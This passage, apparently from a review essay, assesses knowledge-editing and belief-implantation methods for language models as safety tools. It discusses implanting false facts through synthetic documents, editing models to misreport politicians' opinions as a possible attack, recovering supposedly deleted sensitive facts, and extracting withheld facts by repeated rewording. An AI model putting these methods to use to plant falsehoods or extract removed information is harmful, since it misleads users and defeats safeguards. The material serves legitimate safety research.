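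The negation test also lacks a baseline from the unedited model. Before any edit, "English" is a correct continuation of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", because she spoke French. A model that still produces "English" after the edit may only be doing what it did before. It would also help to know how often the unedited model produces "French" there, since that would show whether it ignores "not" with facts it learned in ordinary training.

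In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues made edits from negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and then gave the model the positive prompt. On CounterFact, these edits made Llama-3 assert the statement they were meant to deny (in this example, by answering "English") 75.6% to 86.4% of the time.

In the true-or-false test, Liu and colleagues used the unedited model only to filter the samples. They dropped facts for which the model answered "true" both before and after the edit, which is sensible because those answers can't be credited to the edit. They do not mention dropping facts that went from true to false, which can only lower the score. Still, the gap between producing the new answer and judging it true is large. With Qwen2.5, the edited models produced the new answer for 65.0% to 93.5% of CounterFact prompts but answered "true" for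 the same facts only 27.0% to 37.3% of the time.

The shortcut account is compatible with suppression, because an edit that merely links a name to a word would leave the old fact in place. But the two accounts draw attention to opposite errors. The shortcut account highlights cases where the model gives the new answer when it is wrong, while the suppression account highlights cases where the model returns to the old answer when the new one is wanted. ROME's dependence on the key at the subject's last token can cause both errors.

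### Steadier keys and steering

If rewording defeats an edit by changing its key, one fix is to make the key more stable. Yan and colleagues argue that the model's internal representations cannot provide good keys, because a key would have to stay the same across contexts and still differ from the keys of other facts. They therefore add a module, called Robust Edit Pathway, that separates the editing keys from those representations. It adjusts the keys by contrastive learning, which pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. Across several methods, models and datasets, the module raised success on robustness tests by up to 66.4% without lowering ordinary editing success.

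*The Anatomy of an Edit* instead uses activation steering, which changes a model's internal states while it runs but not its weights. Its method, MEGA, collects internal states from prompts for the old and new answers and fits a linear map from the old-answer states to the new-answer states. When the model is asked about the edited fact, MEGA applies this map across the middle and late layers, where attention had contributed most to promoting new answers. SAKE, an earlier method, steers only the final layer.

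The table gives scores on LLaMA2-7B, where 1.00 is perfect. The first two columns use Ma and colleagues' doubting prompts. The last two test whether an edit carries over to questions that need a second step. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, one type of question asks for that sibling's profession. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the other type asks for the sibling of the label's founder.

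| LLaMA2-7B | Doubt, "something else" | Doubt, with apology | Fact about the new answer | Indirect description of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| SAKE | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| MEGA | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The prewritten apology does not always make the test harder. ROME did better with it here, but worse on GPT-2 XL (0.07 compared with 0.36).

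MEGA's near-perfect scores under doubt also show that an edit can be robust without erasing the old fact. MEGA leaves that fact in the weights, and so does IKE, the method most robust to rewording in Ma and colleagues' tests. Robustness depends on whether the mechanism that hides the old answer activates every time.

MEGA's edits depend on a scope detector from SAKE, which turns the steering on when a prompt is close enough to the edited one. SERAC's classifier serves a similar purpose, and it failed on clozes. The doubting prompts repeat the edit prompt word for word, which probably makes them easy to detect. The paper gives no results for clozes or for long passages about the subject, and it tests only 120 edits per dataset, one at a time.

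Every method scores low on multi-step questions. After an edit to Prince's sibling, a model edited with MEGA would usually keep the new name when a user doubted it, but it correctly answered only 7% of questions like the one about the sibling's profession, fewer than a model edited with ROME.

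## What the findings mean for editing as a safety measure

Researchers have proposed three safety uses for editing: removing private or dangerous knowledge from a model, correcting its beliefs or implanting chosen ones, and changing its opinions or behavior. The first version of Ma and colleagues' paper, *Is it Possible to Edit Large Language Models Robustly?*, mentions all three, suggesting that users could remove toxic knowledge, update information or change a chatbot's "personality".

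The argument for relying on an edit in any of these cases has four premises:

1. The edit changes what the model holds, and not only its reply to one prompt.
2. The change survives the inputs the model will meet.
3. The edit does no harm to the rest of the model.
4. What works for facts also works for values and conduct.

Ma and colleagues tested whether edits hold up under realistic inputs and found that they often do not. Their figures on how often edited models revert to the original answer are also evidence of what the models still retain, though less direct than later work on undoing edits. They did not study side effects, and the first version of their paper leaves opinions, values and codes of behaviour to future work. Their results therefore give no reason to expect editing conduct to go better or worse than editing facts.

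Activation steering can keep a model's new answer in place when users question it, even though the old fact stays in the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers may therefore not need to erase the old fact. A developer who publishes the weights has a stronger need to erase it, because anyone can then alter the weights.

### Removing private or dangerous knowledge

In the published paper, Ma and colleagues relate their results to confidentiality, integrity and availability, three standard aims of information security. Reversion threatens confidentiality because it may reveal information that someone meant to keep hidden. Hallucination threatens integrity and availability because it can spread inaccurate content.

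This section draws inferences from tests on harmless facts. The edits replaced one answer with another, whereas someone removing a home address would want the model to give no address. For removal, reversion therefore matters much more than accuracy. By that measure, ROME does well on the benchmark's own paraphrases but poorly when a related article comes before the prompt.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered a substantial share of the facts that editing methods such as ROME were supposed to have deleted. This agrees with the later finding that one mask can reverse most of the edits it was not trained on. Training a model to forget is not reliable either, since Xie and colleagues could still get answers from a model trained that way.

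### Correcting or implanting beliefs

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible to absurd, one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is ten times the size of Ma and colleagues' main model.

| Kind of false fact | Number | Example |
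|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

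Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. They had a language model write 20 persuasive versions for each fact and used the best. The second was AlphaEdit, the newer locate-then-edit method. The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), in which a language model writes 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treat the false fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The web pages make the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. At about 500 tokens per document, SDF requires 20 million tokens of generated text per fact, which cost roughly $80 with the model they mostly used.

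#### Generality and robustness

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues set tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. After implanting the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of bakeries' maintenance budgets. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. After prompting or SDF, responses fitted the false fact, except for some of the egregious facts, but after AlphaEdit they mostly did not.

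The researchers tested robustness in three ways. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the false fact. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact for four turns. Models edited with SDF kept the false fact in most cases, while prompted models often abandoned it and AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. When told to use common sense about the Kansas vote, the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

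More reasoning did not help models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) recognize that implanted facts were false. When Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens to think critically about an implanted fact, it changed its position in 10% of cases or fewer.

The debate was a milder test than it sounds, at least in the paper's one SDF example. The challenger argues that a four-point margin could hardly have had such large legal effects, but in the printed text it never points out that Kansans voted the amendment down. SDF models gave up the false facts much more often when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true ones than they did in debate.

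When the search returned the false account instead, the unedited model accepted it about as readily for most kinds of fact. This suggests that documents can override SDF facts much as they override ordinary knowledge. The doubt test in Ma and colleagues lacks this sort of control. The result is still a problem for safety uses, because an agent with web access could lose an implanted belief by reading one accurate page.

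#### Internal representation

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal states to sort statements into true and false. A standard probe classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, both after SDF and after prompting. Since prompted models abandoned the same facts under pressure, passing this probe is weak evidence that a belief will last.

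A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to separate the false facts from everything true, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. After SDF, the probes missed every false fact about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. They caught the less plausible false facts. But a probe can succeed for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The generated documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probes seem to have detected this difference.

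#### Where SDF weakens

SDF worked worst on facts that contradict basic knowledge. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the same law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Egregiously false facts also needed more varied training material. On open-ended questions, agreement with a false claim about programmers' comments fell from 80% to 50% when Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones. The probability that the unedited model assigned to a false fact explained around 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures.

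This limits SDF as a way to control beliefs, but it matters less for corrections. A true correction usually fits what a model has learned, so it should resemble the plausible facts more than the absurd ones. Slocum and colleagues did not test this directly, since their main experiments all concern false facts.

#### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit takes a subject and a new answer, but each of the 24 facts came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the description into single sentences and had a language model rewrite each in the form AlphaEdit needs. They report that a short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" left the model unable to connect it with the other edits. A fuller sentence put extra words before the subject or between it and the answer, and those words became mixed into the key. Making more rewrites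 of each claim did not consistently help.

The objection is valid in that these results do not show how AlphaEdit would compare with SDF on a one-line fact such as who wrote *Misery*, the kind of fact AlphaEdit was built to edit. But few beliefs that matter for safety fit into one subject, relation and object, so a method that cannot encode a longer claim is a poor choice for this use. AlphaEdit also has trouble with simple facts, as its high reversion rate on Xie and colleagues' difficult cases showed.

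Training a model on a fact also doesn't guarantee a robust result. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuning baseline failed when the edited fact was doubted, just as the other methods did. Slocum and colleagues attribute much of SDF's success to the variety of its training documents. When they kept the number of documents fixed but used only paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

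### Changing opinions and conduct

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, edited what models say about the opinions of 261 American public figures, and treated such edits as a possible attack. One edit makes a model say that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy. It is challenged with a prompt that says Harris is well known to favour such taxes and asks why the model suggests otherwise. A second language model scored each response 0 if it did not state the new opinion, 1 if it stated the opinion without sound support, and 2 if it added consistent evidence.

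| Average score (0 to 2) | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, challenged | Mistral-7B, direct | Mistral-7B, challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| FT-M (fine-tuning one layer) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| ROME, with evidence | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 1.05 |
| FT-M, with evidence | 1.90 | 0.67 | 1.90 | 0.65 |

In the last two rows, the edit inserts the opinion along with supporting evidence that the model largely invented. FT-M with evidence has the best direct scores in the table, but they fall by about two thirds after a single challenge. A high score on the direct question is therefore a poor guide to how well an edit will last. The edits weakened further when Cao and colleagues used reworded challenges over several turns.

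ROME's small drop on Llama is consistent with its poor result in Ma and colleagues' doubt test. Cao and colleagues' challenge repeats the edited opinion while questioning it, which may help the model keep that opinion. The scores are also averages, so a score of 0.91 could mean that nearly every response states the opinion without support, or that half of them support it well and the rest have reverted.

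Reasoning weakened the edits more than the challenge did. On multiple-choice questions, ROME-edited Llama chose the new opinion 94.5% of the time. When instructed to analyse the evidence first, it both chose the new opinion and gave an analysis consistent with it in only 33.0% of responses. Many current models reason before they answer, so a test that asks for only the answer may make an edit look more robust than it is.

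These edits all concern facts about other people's opinions. Making a model misreport Harris's position on taxes does not change the model's own values, so the study gives only indirect evidence about editing conduct. ROME's approach may also not carry over to conduct, because it attaches a change to the name of a subject, while a rule such as "do not deceive the user" applies whatever the subject is. SDF does not have this restriction, but Slocum and colleagues tested it only on isolated factual beliefs, and they list larger belief systems and normative beliefs among the open questions.

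### Harm to the rest of the model

Even a single edit can affect answers it was not meant to change. After Cao and colleagues used ROME to edit one of a public figure's positions, Llama's score for correctly reporting that person's other positions fell from 1.73 to 0.08. Its score for other people's positions on the same issue fell less, from 1.74 to 0.75. We would expect this pattern if the edit were tied to the person's name.

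The usual tests miss some damage entirely. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, examined how a model chooses between a document and its stored knowledge on unedited facts. For each of 174 such facts, Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a passage and compared the probability of the model's original answer with that of a rival answer. A wider gap means a more confident choice, and in an undamaged model, more confident choices should be correct more often.

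After 1,000 edits, these gaps were more alike. When the passage made a false claim, their spread fell by 38% with MEMIT and by 36% with a cautious form of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

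The problem hardly showed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the LoRA model scored 62.75%, exactly as before, and the MEMIT model scored 60.50%. But when Anand had the models answer questions with retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% for LoRA and 45.4% for MEMIT. Anand made this test deliberately harsh by supplying a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one with every question. The LoRA model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, also roughly tripled. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the size of the effect varied threefold with the order of the edits.

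For safety, the direction of the result matters more than its exact size. Making many edits to remove hazards could leave a model easier to mislead with planted documents, and the standard editing scores would not show this. In three of the five model and method combinations Anand tried, 1,000 edits reduced MMLU scores to chance level while edit success stayed at 100%.

In an earlier paper, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that most methods preserved general ability for only a few dozen successive edits, and that a few dozen could also weaken safety. Those results date from the period of Llama-2 and the first Mistral models. The safety tests were also narrow. TruthfulQA checks whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and Li and colleagues used ToxiGen to check whether it can classify toxic text. Neither shows whether a model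 would refuse a dangerous request. Many scores improved after 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attributed to severe disruption of the model's knowledge, so the higher scores are hard to interpret as evidence for or against safety.

### How much failure is acceptable

Editing can be reasonable when mistakes do little harm. Suppose a company appoints a new chief executive and an edit makes a model give the right name 98% of the time. The unedited model would have been wrong every time, and a user who gets the old name can look up the new one. A handful of such edits, with a check for side effects, may well be worth making.

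The same 2% failure rate is more serious when the edit is meant to withhold a dangerous fact, because a person who wants the fact can keep rephrasing the question. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. Some facts might never come out, while others might come out every time with a particular wording, which people could share. Average scores over a fixed set of prompts do not measure this risk, because a person needs to find only one wording that works, and the information cannot be taken back afterwards.

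A false replacement answer gives some protection, since someone who sees both answers may not know which is true. It protects least when the answer is easy to check, as with a phone number, which a stranger can test by calling.

Editing may be useful alongside other safeguards. If an edit fails in 20% of attempts and a separate filter misses 10% of the answers it should block, only 2% of attempts get past both. This figure assumes that the failures are independent, but an unusual wording could defeat both the edit and the filter.

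Safety researchers also implant beliefs and quirks in test models to see whether auditors can discover them. A failed edit in this setting spoils an experiment but doesn't expose anyone's secrets. SDF suits this work, but it has one known flaw. Models often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Slocum and colleagues recommend that the generated documents not describe the fact as surprising.

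SDF and activation steering both maintain a new answer better than locate-then-edit methods do, so they are better candidates for correcting beliefs. Neither has been shown to remove knowledge, and Slocum and colleagues did not focus on whether an adversary could extract what SDF had overwritten.
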